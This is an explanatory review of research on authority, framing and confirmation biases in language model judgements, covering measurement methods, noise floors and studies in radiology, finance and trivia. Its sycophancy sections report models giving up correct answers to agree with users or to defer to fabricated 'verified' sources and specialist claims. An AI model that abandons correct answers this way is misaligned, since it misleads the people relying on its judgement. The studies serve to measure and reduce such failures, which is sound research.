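# Authority, framing and confirmation biases in language model judgements, and whether they are stronger in combination

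## What counts as a cognitive bias in a language model's judgement?

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge a matter on something other than its merits. Psychologists have described well over a hundred in people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, and their answers show some of the same biases. A model may judge a loan application or a diagnosis differently if the text it receives (the prompt) names an expert, describes the same figures more negatively or mentions the user's existing opinion.

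An authority effect is a change in judgement that comes from the rank, expertise or citation behind a claim. A framing effect is a change that comes from wording the same information differently. A confirmation effect is a tendency to favour an existing belief when seeking or weighing evidence. All three terms come from psychology, where each effect has been shown in a classic experiment.

### The three effects in people

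Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men for what they believed was a study of memory. An experimenter in a grey technician's coat told each of them to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, one step stronger each time. The shocks were fake and the man was an accomplice, but nearly all the participants believed the shocks were real. Twenty-six of the 40 continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. Psychology students given a description of the set-up had expected about 1% of people to go that far. Milgram measured obedience to orders. The authority effect in a judgement is a milder, related effect in which a person or a model gives a claim more credit because of who makes it.

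The standard example of framing is a choice about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to choose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. In this version, 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although the outcomes were identical.

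Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. The students could propose other sets of three numbers, learn whether each one fitted, and announce the rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right at the first announcement, while 22 announced something narrower, most often that the numbers rise by two. Those 22 had tried fewer than four sets on average, mostly ones that agreed with their current guess. The six who got it right had tried an average of eight, and far more of those sets went against their guesses.

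### A pattern in the answers

A language model shows a bias when its answers move in a consistent direction in response to a change in the prompt that should make no difference. The term describes this behaviour and does not imply that the model fears death when it favours "90% survive" over "10% die", or that it respects professors when it sides with one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that describing models in mental terms can lead users to take generated text as evidence of belief or understanding, and *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites similar cautions going back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1985.

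The caution also matters in practice, because human experiments suggest which cues to try but models do not always respond to them as people do. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared seven models and found that anchoring (the pull of a number mentioned beforehand) affected them in the same direction as people, while four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in every model. The evidence for that reversal was firm only for framing, but a test that looked only for the human pattern would have missed it.

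Whether a change of answer is a mistake depends on what prompted it. Two descriptions of the same outcome should lead to the same choice, so a consistent framing effect is a fault whichever answer is better. But an expert's opinion can be good evidence, and a model that ignored a cardiologist's reading of an ECG would often judge worse. Tests of authority bias therefore need cases with a known right answer, or credentials that have no bearing on the question.

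### Asking the same case twice

The basic test gives a model the same case twice and changes only the cue, the feature of the prompt under study. For example, a model could judge 100 loan applications, each with two prompts. The first gives the applicant's income, debts and history and asks for a decision. The second adds only that a senior credit officer favours rejection. The decision without the cue is the baseline. If the two decisions differ for 12 of the 100 applications, the flip rate is 12%.

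The cue may not have caused all twelve changes. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an approval once and a rejection the next time. Suppose that sending the plain prompt again changes 5 decisions. That 5% is the noise floor, the flip rate without the cue, and it leaves about 7 points for the cue. With only 100 cases, the margin of error on this 7-point difference is roughly as large as the difference.

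Noise floors vary a good deal. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen invented patient cases to a clinical agent, a model that works through a task in steps, and repeated each case ten times without altering anything. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution over controlled drugs, where the prompt set out no criteria. The overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Turning off random word choice removed the disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own machine, but not in a model they reached through a commercial service.

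Noise can be mistaken for bias unless a study also measures how often answers change when the same question is asked again. For two of the three closed models in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed the answer about as often as repeating the question did. Other effects are much larger than the noise. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), rerunning the baseline shifted the results by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 18 points for the cues. Another check is to compare an effect with that of random changes in wording, as *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) does for flip rates in high-stakes decisions.

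Subtracting the floor has a catch, though. Say a model approves a particular loan with probability p under the plain prompt and q when the cue is present. The chance that one answer to each prompt will differ is p(1−q) + q(1−p), and Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this equals

½[2p(1−p) + 2q(1−q)] + (q−p)².

The first part is the average of the two prompts' noise floors. The cue adds only the square of its effect on the chance of approval. If it raises that chance from 50% to 60%, the floors average 49% and the expected flip rate is 50%, so a ten-point effect adds only one point to the flip rate. The 7 points in the loan example therefore don't measure how many applications the cue influenced, and a flip rate at the level of the floor doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

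The direction of the flips is often more informative than their number. Suppose 12 of a model's decisions flip when a credit officer advises rejection. Six flips each way would look like noise, but chance alone would produce 11 flips to rejection and one to approval less than 1% of the time.

### A score for graded answers

A yes-or-no decision can only flip or stay. For answers on a scale, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, devised a score that also records how far the answer moved, and which way:

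m = k(|Δ₁| − |Δ₂|) / max(|Δ₁|, |Δ₂|), with Δ₁ = a₁ − y₁ and Δ₂ = a₂ − y₂.

Here a₁ is typically the answer to the version without the cue, and a₂ the answer to the version with it. The values y₁ and y₂ are reference points on the answer scale, often zero, and each Δ is the distance of an answer from its reference point. The factor k is +1 or −1, depending on the order of the options, so that a positive m means a shift in the same direction as the human bias. Dividing by the larger distance keeps m between −1 and 1.

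Suppose a model rates a plan 4 out of 7 in neutral wording and 6 in flattering wording. With both reference points at zero and k = −1, the score is −(4 − 6)/6, or about 0.33. A rise from 1 to 3 is also two points but scores about 0.67, twice as much. This dependence on where the ratings fall on the scale matters more when measuring the interaction between two cues, which is the gap between their joint effect and the effect predicted from each cue alone.

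Malberg and colleagues applied the score to 30 biases in 20 models, using 30,000 tests built around management decisions. Framing averaged 0.41, among the highest results, and anchoring 0.39. A baseline that answered at random averaged zero because its positive and negative shifts cancelled out. But when the researchers ignored the sign and averaged the size of the shifts, the baseline scored 0.54, higher than every real model. An unsigned score can therefore make erratic answers look biased, much as an uncorrected flip rate does.

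### A survey without pairs

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of the subject, reports more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models to thousands of variations on 220 scenarios developed with psychologists. The scenarios cover eight biases, including framing and confirmation, and do not use paired prompts. A typical framing question offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased because 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive.

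Averaged over the eight biases, the share of bias-consistent answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. Confirmation bias appeared in 10 to 13% of answers, depending on how detailed the prompt was. About half the answers to the framing questions were biased.

Larger models generally showed less bias, up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the biased share fell from 57.3% at half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 30.6% at 32 billion, and it was no lower at 72 billion. Knipper and colleagues also attribute a reduction of up to 39.5% to model size. But that figure matches the percentage-point gap between the best and worst models in the survey, which differ in many ways besides size, so the comparison within one family is more reliable evidence of the effect of size.

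More detailed prompts reduced the share of biased answers modestly on average, from 39% with the barest prompts to 34.5% with the fullest. On questions about availability, where a vivid example distorts a judgement of likelihood, the share dropped from 28% to 13%. But on questions about overattribution, the habit of blaming a person's character for what circumstances may explain, it rose from 33% to 48% by the third of five levels of detail. Knipper and colleagues suspect that the extra text sometimes drew attention to the misleading part of the question.

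These percentages cannot be compared with a flip rate, because each is the share of answers of a certain type to a single prompt, with no version that leaves out the cue. A model that always picked the second surgeon, even when both records were restated as survival rates, would score 100% on the survey and 0% on a paired test. Its error would come from poor arithmetic or a habit of picking the last option. A model that guessed would also score highly. Its answers would count as biased half the time on the surgeon question, and two times in three on a question where "good" and "bad" both count as biased and only "neither" does not. Irrelevant replies count in the model's favour, because the score subtracts only the biased ones. The survey is useful for comparing models on the same questions, but it cannot show how much of a judgement is due to the cue.

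### Where the biases may come from

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Later tuning, often on examples of instructions and good responses, turns it into an assistant. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran an experiment to try to find out which stage affects a model's biases more. They tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeated every combination with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models.

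The tuned models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 on a measure of separation where 1 is perfect, while grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores indicate weak separation, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

Tuning still affects a model's bias. Before tuning, the believability of a conclusion had almost no effect on T5's judgement of a valid argument (a score of −0.03); afterwards the score was 0.50. OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent tendency that tuning brings out. That is plausible, though their comparison doesn't separate pretraining from the differences in architecture between T5 and OLMo. The experiment also covered only small, older models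 and instruction data, so it doesn't show what the reinforcement learning used for current assistants adds.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Researchers mainly measure it by stating an opinion and seeing whether the model moves towards it, or by challenging an answer and seeing whether the model takes it back. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used both methods on eleven recent models. They replayed a question and an answer, added one line from the user, and asked again. They then took how often the answer changed with that line and subtracted how often it changed without it.

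On moral questions, the models' rankings under the two methods were almost unrelated. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 percentage points and a hesitant challenge moved it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. A single sycophancy score is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the user's message. Not every retraction is sycophantic, either. On arithmetic problems, one model reworked the sum under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without writing out any working.

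Sycophancy overlaps with the authority and confirmation effects but is distinct from both. An authority effect depends on the standing of whoever makes a claim, who may be a third party outside the conversation. A confirmation effect concerns how a model searches for and weighs evidence, and the favoured belief may be the model's own. A user who writes "I'm a cardiologist and I'm sure this is a heart attack" could trigger all three. To distinguish them, a tester has to remove the title but keep the opinion, attribute the same opinion to somebody else, and check how the model then weighs evidence against it.

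## How far does a claim of authority move a model's answer?

In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave five chatbots 200 dental radiology cases, half with an image and half in text alone. Each chatbot saw each case in three versions. The first asked only for the most likely diagnosis. The second added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the third attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist radiologist. Comparing the second and third versions shows how much the specialist's title adds.

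The chatbots got 58.8% of the cases right with the plain version and 35.5% when the prompt included a specialist's wrong diagnosis. The odds that they would adopt the wrong diagnosis were 2.9 times as high when it was attributed to a specialist as when it was unattributed. DeepSeek V3.2 lost the least accuracy, 15.5 percentage points, while Gemini 3 lost 32.5. The chatbots' stated confidence fell less than their accuracy did, from 90% to 77%, and with the specialist's diagnosis in the prompt it was about the same for right and wrong answers.

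Geduk and colleagues asked for each diagnosis only once per version, so they could not measure the noise floor. But random variation would not shift answers towards the suggested diagnosis, let alone shift them further when a specialist endorsed it. Their result also fits a much larger study by Omar and colleagues, which Geduk and colleagues summarise. The 20 models in that study accepted 31.7% of fabricated medical statements in neutral wording. Omar's team also tested the same statements with ten kinds of fallacious argument, and an appeal to authority was one of only two that made the models significantly more likely to accept them.

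### Board-style radiology questions

*Cognitively Biased Prompt Effects on Large Language Model Accuracy for Radiology Board-Style Examination Questions* (Dietrich et al., 2026) compared an authority cue with two other misleading cues. The authority cue was a confident, expert-sounding statement. The complexity cue suggested that the more sophisticated answer was better, and the anchoring cue drew attention to a misleading fact. Ten models answered 200 text questions and 200 questions with images, in the style of the American radiology board examination. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones.

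| Prompt | Accuracy on text questions | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Anchoring cue | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Complexity cue | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Authority cue | 63.7% | 14.6% |

The accuracies under each cue come from *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news article by the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal. On text, the authority cue lowered accuracy about twice as much as the complexity cue and nearly five times as much as the anchoring cue. But the cues differ in content as well as authority, so the gaps between them do not measure the effect of expertise alone.

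Guessing without regard to the images or the cue would score 25% on these questions. The models scored lower than that under all three cues, so the wording must have drawn them towards wrong answers. Authority had no special effect here, since a hint that the sophisticated answer was preferable lowered scores almost as much.

Geduk and colleagues found no such overall difference between images and text. This may be because they tried to make their two sets of cases equally difficult, whereas Dietrich's models were already 25 points less accurate on images before any cue appeared. A misleading remark can more easily sway a model that is uncertain about an image.

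Dietrich and colleagues tried two remedies. In a "bias audit", they told the models to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering, which raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text and 15.8 on images. Showing the models one example of a cue leading to a wrong answer raised it by 4.0 points on text and 24.9 on images. Neither remedy restored accuracy to the level of the plain prompt. The cues in the study were all meant to mislead, so the gains do not show whether a model with the same instructions would still make use of an expert who was right.

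### The standing of the source

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and then added a note that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". The note overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers in seven of the models. It overturned 0.6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the researchers could not score about 23% of that model's replies. They also varied the wording of the note for the five models with public weights. In all five, a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and a verified source the most. Every version of the note named the same wrong answer, so the difference came from how authoritative the wording sounded.

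A user who claimed to be an expert influenced most of the models much less than a verified source did. GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers rose by 34.5 points when the verified source endorsed them and fell by 3.1 points when a self-described "domain expert" did. For Grok 4.20, the rate rose by 79.6 and 0.8 points, respectively. The two endorsements had more similar effects on Qwen3.5 and the two OLMo models.

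Kumar and Chopra also found signs of this difference inside the models. When they suppressed a pattern of internal activity in Qwen3.5 that accompanies a source's endorsement, the model's agreement with wrong sources fell by 70 points and its agreement with wrong users fell by 17. Suppressing the corresponding pattern for users reduced agreement with sources by 11 points and with users by 42. Training a model to defer less to users may therefore do little to reduce its deference to documents and search results.

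The endorser's rank also matters. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, saying that a person of a certain rank "thinks the answer is" a particular option. They used four ranks in each field and tested eleven models. Higher-ranked endorsers generally moved the models' answers more, whether the option they endorsed was right or wrong.

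The clearest case was an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which got 54.3% of medical questions right unaided. A wrong answer from a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6. Right answers from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points, but those from the student lowered it by 12.7. The model apparently treated an option as less likely to be correct because a beginner had picked it.

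Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, without letting it write out any working. Four of the eleven models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. For these four, the experiment shows how much a title shifts the immediate answer, but not how much of that shift remains after they have worked through the problem.

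### Citations on true and false claims

The largest test of authority cues is AuthorityBench, which Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) introduced in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. It contains 220,564 prompts built from 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each prompt pairs a true or false claim with a real or fabricated citation, with about 55,000 prompts per combination. Every claim also appears without a citation, as a baseline. Each citation includes an author, publication and year, and 40 templates vary how the citations fit into the text.

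Three small models answered the full set, and four others answered a balanced sample of 15,000. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, then labelled each reply as a "hallucination" or not, which here means roughly a factual error. The table shows the results when Khurana and colleagues attached a fabricated citation to a claim.

| Model | Change in errors on true claims | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
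| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 points | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 points | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 points | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 points | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 points | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 points | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 points | No clear change |

On false claims, the falls ranged from 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13.9 for Llama, and the largest rise was 4.6 points. Fabricated citations increased errors on true claims, but real citations did too in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini.

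The prestige of the publication made almost no difference. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 journals and other venues into four tiers, and error rates varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers, in no consistent order. The citation's position and format mattered more, with error rates differing by 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening the sentence with "According to" and the source usually produced the most errors, and a bare name and year usually produced the fewest.

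The paper describes a true claim with a fabricated citation as the worst condition for every model, but two models made more errors on one of its baselines, false claims with no citation. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42% of these baseline prompts and 24% of the prompts that paired a true claim with a fabricated citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 19% and 16%.

### Deference or doubt?

Deference cannot explain the extra errors on true claims. The citation supports the claim, so a model that deferred to it would accept more claims of both kinds, making fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted fewer of both, and had the three largest increases in errors on true claims. This is what one would expect if a citation made these models more likely to reject the claim it accompanied. Only the small increases in errors on false claims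 in the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini look like an authority effect, and those models also made more errors on true claims.

The grader may have counted sensible doubt about a made-up reference as an error. Suppose a model is given a true claim with a fabricated citation and replies that it does not recognise the paper and cannot confirm the claim. The grader could mark this reply wrong for not accepting the claim, even though it contains no false statement. The same reply to a false claim would probably pass. A model that often replied this way would show more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, as those three models did.

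Khurana and colleagues gave the grader the correct label for each claim and details of the source, and it returned only a yes or a no. The paper does not print the grader's instructions, so it is unclear how the grader was told to treat a justified doubt. Two researchers also annotated a sample of 1,500 replies, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the people and the grader could apply a definition of error consistently, but not that the definition made an exception for a model that questioned a fake reference. Without any citation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error rate of 32% on true claims and 17% on false ones, which is another reason for suspicion because a tendency to withhold agreement would produce this pattern.

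Half of the citations came from a different field from the claim, which was another reason to doubt them. For legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2 had an error rate of 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other fields. The general knowledge claims came from Wikipedia and had no real citations of their own, so Khurana and colleagues used citations from the other three fields. A "real" citation for a fact about a film might therefore be a medical paper. Fabricated citations did the most harm on general knowledge, with error rates of up to 78% on true claims.

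AuthorityBench is good evidence that an irrelevant or invented reference can disrupt an answer, but weak evidence that models defer to authority. Prestige had a negligible effect in AuthorityBench, whereas sources with higher standing had more influence in the experiments by Kumar and Chopra and by Mammen and colleagues. This difference also suggests that the models in AuthorityBench were not deferring to authority.

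### When is deference reasonable?

Models are not always wrong to defer to authority, because expert testimony is evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the evidence the model had at the time, whether or not the new answer is right. Deferring to a reliable source can be reasonable even when the source is mistaken, because the model does not have the correct answer to check against.

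Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far such testimony should move an answer. Suppose a question has k options. A model gives probability a to option A and a smaller probability b to option B, and then learns that a source has chosen B. If the source is right with probability r and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, the odds of B against A become

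(b/a) × r(k − 1)/(1 − r).

If a source that is right 90% of the time endorses B, one of four options, the endorsement multiplies the odds of B against A by 27. A model that had given A 90% and B 5% should switch to B, which is now ahead by 1.5 to 1. A model that had given A 99% and B 0.5% should keep A, which is still ahead by about 7 to 1. A switch from A to B would look the same in both models, but it would be a mistake only in the second.

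A flip rate alone therefore cannot show that a model deferred too much. Counting only the questions that the model first got right, as Kumar and Chopra did, does not help much, because a right answer may have been little better than a guess. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's revised probability with the one that Bayes' rule implies from the model's own earlier estimates. This shows when a model moves too far given its own stated beliefs, but it does not test whether those beliefs were sensible.

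The results of Mammen and colleagues give some support to deference. In their medical test, the physician's right answers raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 38.1 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 35.6. If those averages held in ordinary use, listening to the physician would improve the model's accuracy as long as the physician was right more than 48% of the time, as most presumably are. The eleven models got only 18% to 36% of the algebra questions right unaided, so they had good reason to listen to a professor. The chatbots in the dental study got 59% of diagnoses right, so they too had reason to listen to a specialist.

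The objection to this defence is that a model rarely gets an opinion directly from an expert. It usually gets a sentence saying that an expert holds a view, and anybody can write such a sentence. Similarly, a "verified" label on a web page is no evidence that anyone verified the page. The r in the formula should therefore be the reliability of such claims, which may be much lower than that of physicians or professors.

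An experiment by Shapira and colleagues suggests that current models give too much weight to claims of authority. They attached wrong answers to factual questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could answer correctly. An answer returned by a lookup tool was among the most persuasive cues, but most of the models shifted nearly as far toward the wrong answer when the user reported that a tool had returned it. The user's report should count for less than the tool's own output, because a user can misread a result or invent one.

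Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree with users to gain approval. In some prompts, they told the models that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief shifted the answers by a similar amount either way. This fits the view that models treat the belief as information about the question, though they may give it too much weight.

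### Tests that leave no excuse

A model has no good reason to defer to an authority when the prompt contains enough to settle the answer. If a contract in the prompt gives a deadline of 1 March and a lawyer says it is 1 April, a model that changes its answer to 1 April has made an error. The same is true if the model changes its answer to a sum it can check. Before adding the claim of authority, a tester should ask the question several times to confirm that the model reliably gets it right.

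Another way to exclude the defence is to use a source that carries no information, such as a celebrated cellist's opinion on a tax rule. A source with a stated accuracy no better than chance can also work. Shapira and colleagues described sources as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed them more often as the figure rose, which is the right direction. But their questions, from the MMLU-Pro test, have up to ten options. On a ten-option question, even a source that is right 20% of the time beats chance, and by the formula above its endorsement should slightly more than double the odds, so following it is not necessarily a mistake.

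None of the studies described here fully meets these conditions. Geduk and colleagues isolated the effect of the specialist's title, but a specialist's opinion should count for more than an anonymous remark, so part of the difference is legitimate. Dietrich's board questions come closer in one respect, because rational deference to an expert cannot explain their result. The idea that a sophisticated answer is preferable is hardly evidence about a scan, yet it lowered accuracy on image questions from 59.5% to 15.1%.

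### The cost of less deference

If the experts in a test are always wrong, a model can score well by ignoring them. Shapira and colleagues therefore gave models wrong suggestions on questions the models had answered correctly, and right suggestions on an equal number they had answered incorrectly. A model would get half of these questions right by either always following the suggestions or always ignoring them. To score higher, it would have to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

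Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the prompt presented the source of the suggestion as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 must have turned down many useful corrections, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted nearly every error. An ordinary measure of sycophancy would miss the first problem and make Opus 5 look much the better model.

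Instructions against agreeing with the user had a similar side effect. They made models less likely to follow both users and credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four recent models). Shapira and colleagues found a possible reason in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Of the billions of weights in each model, they set to zero the 1,000 that seemed most important for agreement with mistaken users. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works. Their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

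Kumar and Chopra's experiments suggest that deference to users and deference to credible sources are at least partly separable. Shapira's team found that only about a third of the 1,000 weights reappeared when they repeated the selection with credible sources in place of users, compared with 70% to 85% when they used new examples of agreement with users. A more selective remedy may therefore be possible. Kumar and Chopra suppressed a pattern linked to authority in Qwen3.5, which reduced its agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2% with no detectable loss of accuracy on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. They did not test whether the model could still learn from a correct source.

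## Does the same information, worded differently, get a different answer?

An expert's opinion can be evidence, so a model may be right to follow it. It is harder to defend a model that changes its answer when the same information is worded differently. Suppose a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup, and tells a chatbot that the investment has a 60% chance of paying off. Another user in the same position says it has a 40% chance of not paying off. Both have given the same odds, so a consistent adviser should tell them the same thing.

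A little arithmetic shows why. If success would be worth B to the user and failure would cost C, the investment is worth

pB − (1 − p)C,

where p is the chance of success. It is worth making when p is greater than C/(B + C). A cautious user can give C more weight, which raises the bar, but the bar stays in the same place whether the user mentions p or 1 − p.

A user who mentions failure may be worried, and an adviser could reasonably respond to that. But this hint is weak evidence compared with a stated probability, and a model that acts on it will give different advice to people who face the same choice.

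### Chances of success and chances of failure

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on pairs like the startup example. They prepared 240 decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes, and gave each a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success in turn. The gain wording stated the chance that the action would have a good outcome, and the loss wording stated the chance that it would not. The models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain", and rate its risk from 1 to 5.

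The advice differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%, and all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change, with 1,301 of the 2,153 cases, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". At least 92% of the changes therefore made the advice more cautious under loss wording. Random variation would have produced about as many changes in each direction.

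Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 when it was 80%. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced each response, and they found that the responses to loss wording made the action sound riskier.

GPT-4o-mini changed its advice most often, in 63.3% of comparisons, and Qwen3-VL-235B least often, in 21.6%. GPT-5 did so in 33.4%, slightly more than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

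To measure how often answers change by chance, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios as conversational messages and put each version to three of the models three times. Answers to the same wording differed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to gain and loss wording differed in 34.3%. The gap of 27 percentage points probably understates the influence of the wording, because a shift in the probability of an answer raises the rate at which answers differ by only the square of that shift.

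Overall, the conversational messages produced about as many changes as the original templates did for the same scenarios, but individual models were less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 14.1% of the conversational comparisons and 32.6% of those in the full test, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 32.0% and 22.8%. The choice of scenarios may explain some of these differences, but they are a reason not to treat one rate as a fixed property of a model.

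### A standard form for probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the conversational messages. In the first, they told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the user had described the outcome positively or negatively. This reduced the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 22.8%. In the second, they replaced the user's statement with a standard sentence that gave the chance of success and then the chance of failure. The rate fell to 6.7%, about the same as the noise floor.

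In the second result, the standard sentence made the gain and loss versions of a message identical, so only random variation could make the answers differ. This doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to wording. The remedy is still useful, but it depends on converting messages correctly. Zhang and colleagues filled in the sentence from a template, whereas a working system would have to find the probability in whatever the user wrote and identify the outcome it referred to.

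Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that consistent advice can still be bad. Most of their scenarios have no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether gain wording, loss wording or the standard form led to better advice. Medical cases sometimes allow such a comparison. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with specialist teams on the treatment of unruptured brain aneurysms. It tested emotional cues rather than gain or loss wording. Between 78% and 97% of recommendations stayed the same when the patient replaced the clinician as narrator or sounded anxious. With an anxious patient, ten recommendations moved towards the specialists' decision and eighteen moved away, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

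A model may also respond differently to two wordings that contain no probabilities, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men", which express much the same stereotype. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had eight small open models consider the opposite wording of a question, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise their first response. On a test of social stereotypes, this reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92% on average. Overall bias also fell by 93%, so the difference may have shrunk mainly because little bias was left.

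### Reading more before choosing

A model with more information about its options might rely less on how the prompt describes them. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested this with four scenarios modelled on the disease problem. The scenarios put 600 people, 600 hectares, 600 pieces of equipment or $600,000 at risk. The safe option was certain to save a third, and the risky option would save either all or none. Each scenario had one version worded as gains and another worded as losses.

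In one condition, the model saw no information cards before choosing. In the others, it could read up to two, three or four of seven cards, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows the framing gap, the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
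| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Chandramouli and Gernand decided in advance to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met this standard. Several other gaps were below 10 points, but their confidence intervals extended beyond that limit. GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

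The smaller gaps do not necessarily mean that information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, and at the three- and four-card limits the models opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs. Without cards, four of the six models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so an extra reason for caution would mainly raise their rate of safe choices under loss wording, which would narrow the gap. The cards also described outcomes both as saved and as lost, much like Zhang's standard sentence, and the prompt changed from a single question without cards to two steps with them. Between two and four cards, where the format stayed the same, the gap shrank in four models and grew in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini.

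Paraphrasing also changed the results. Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased each original scenario twice, keeping its numbers and its gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap varied between these versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

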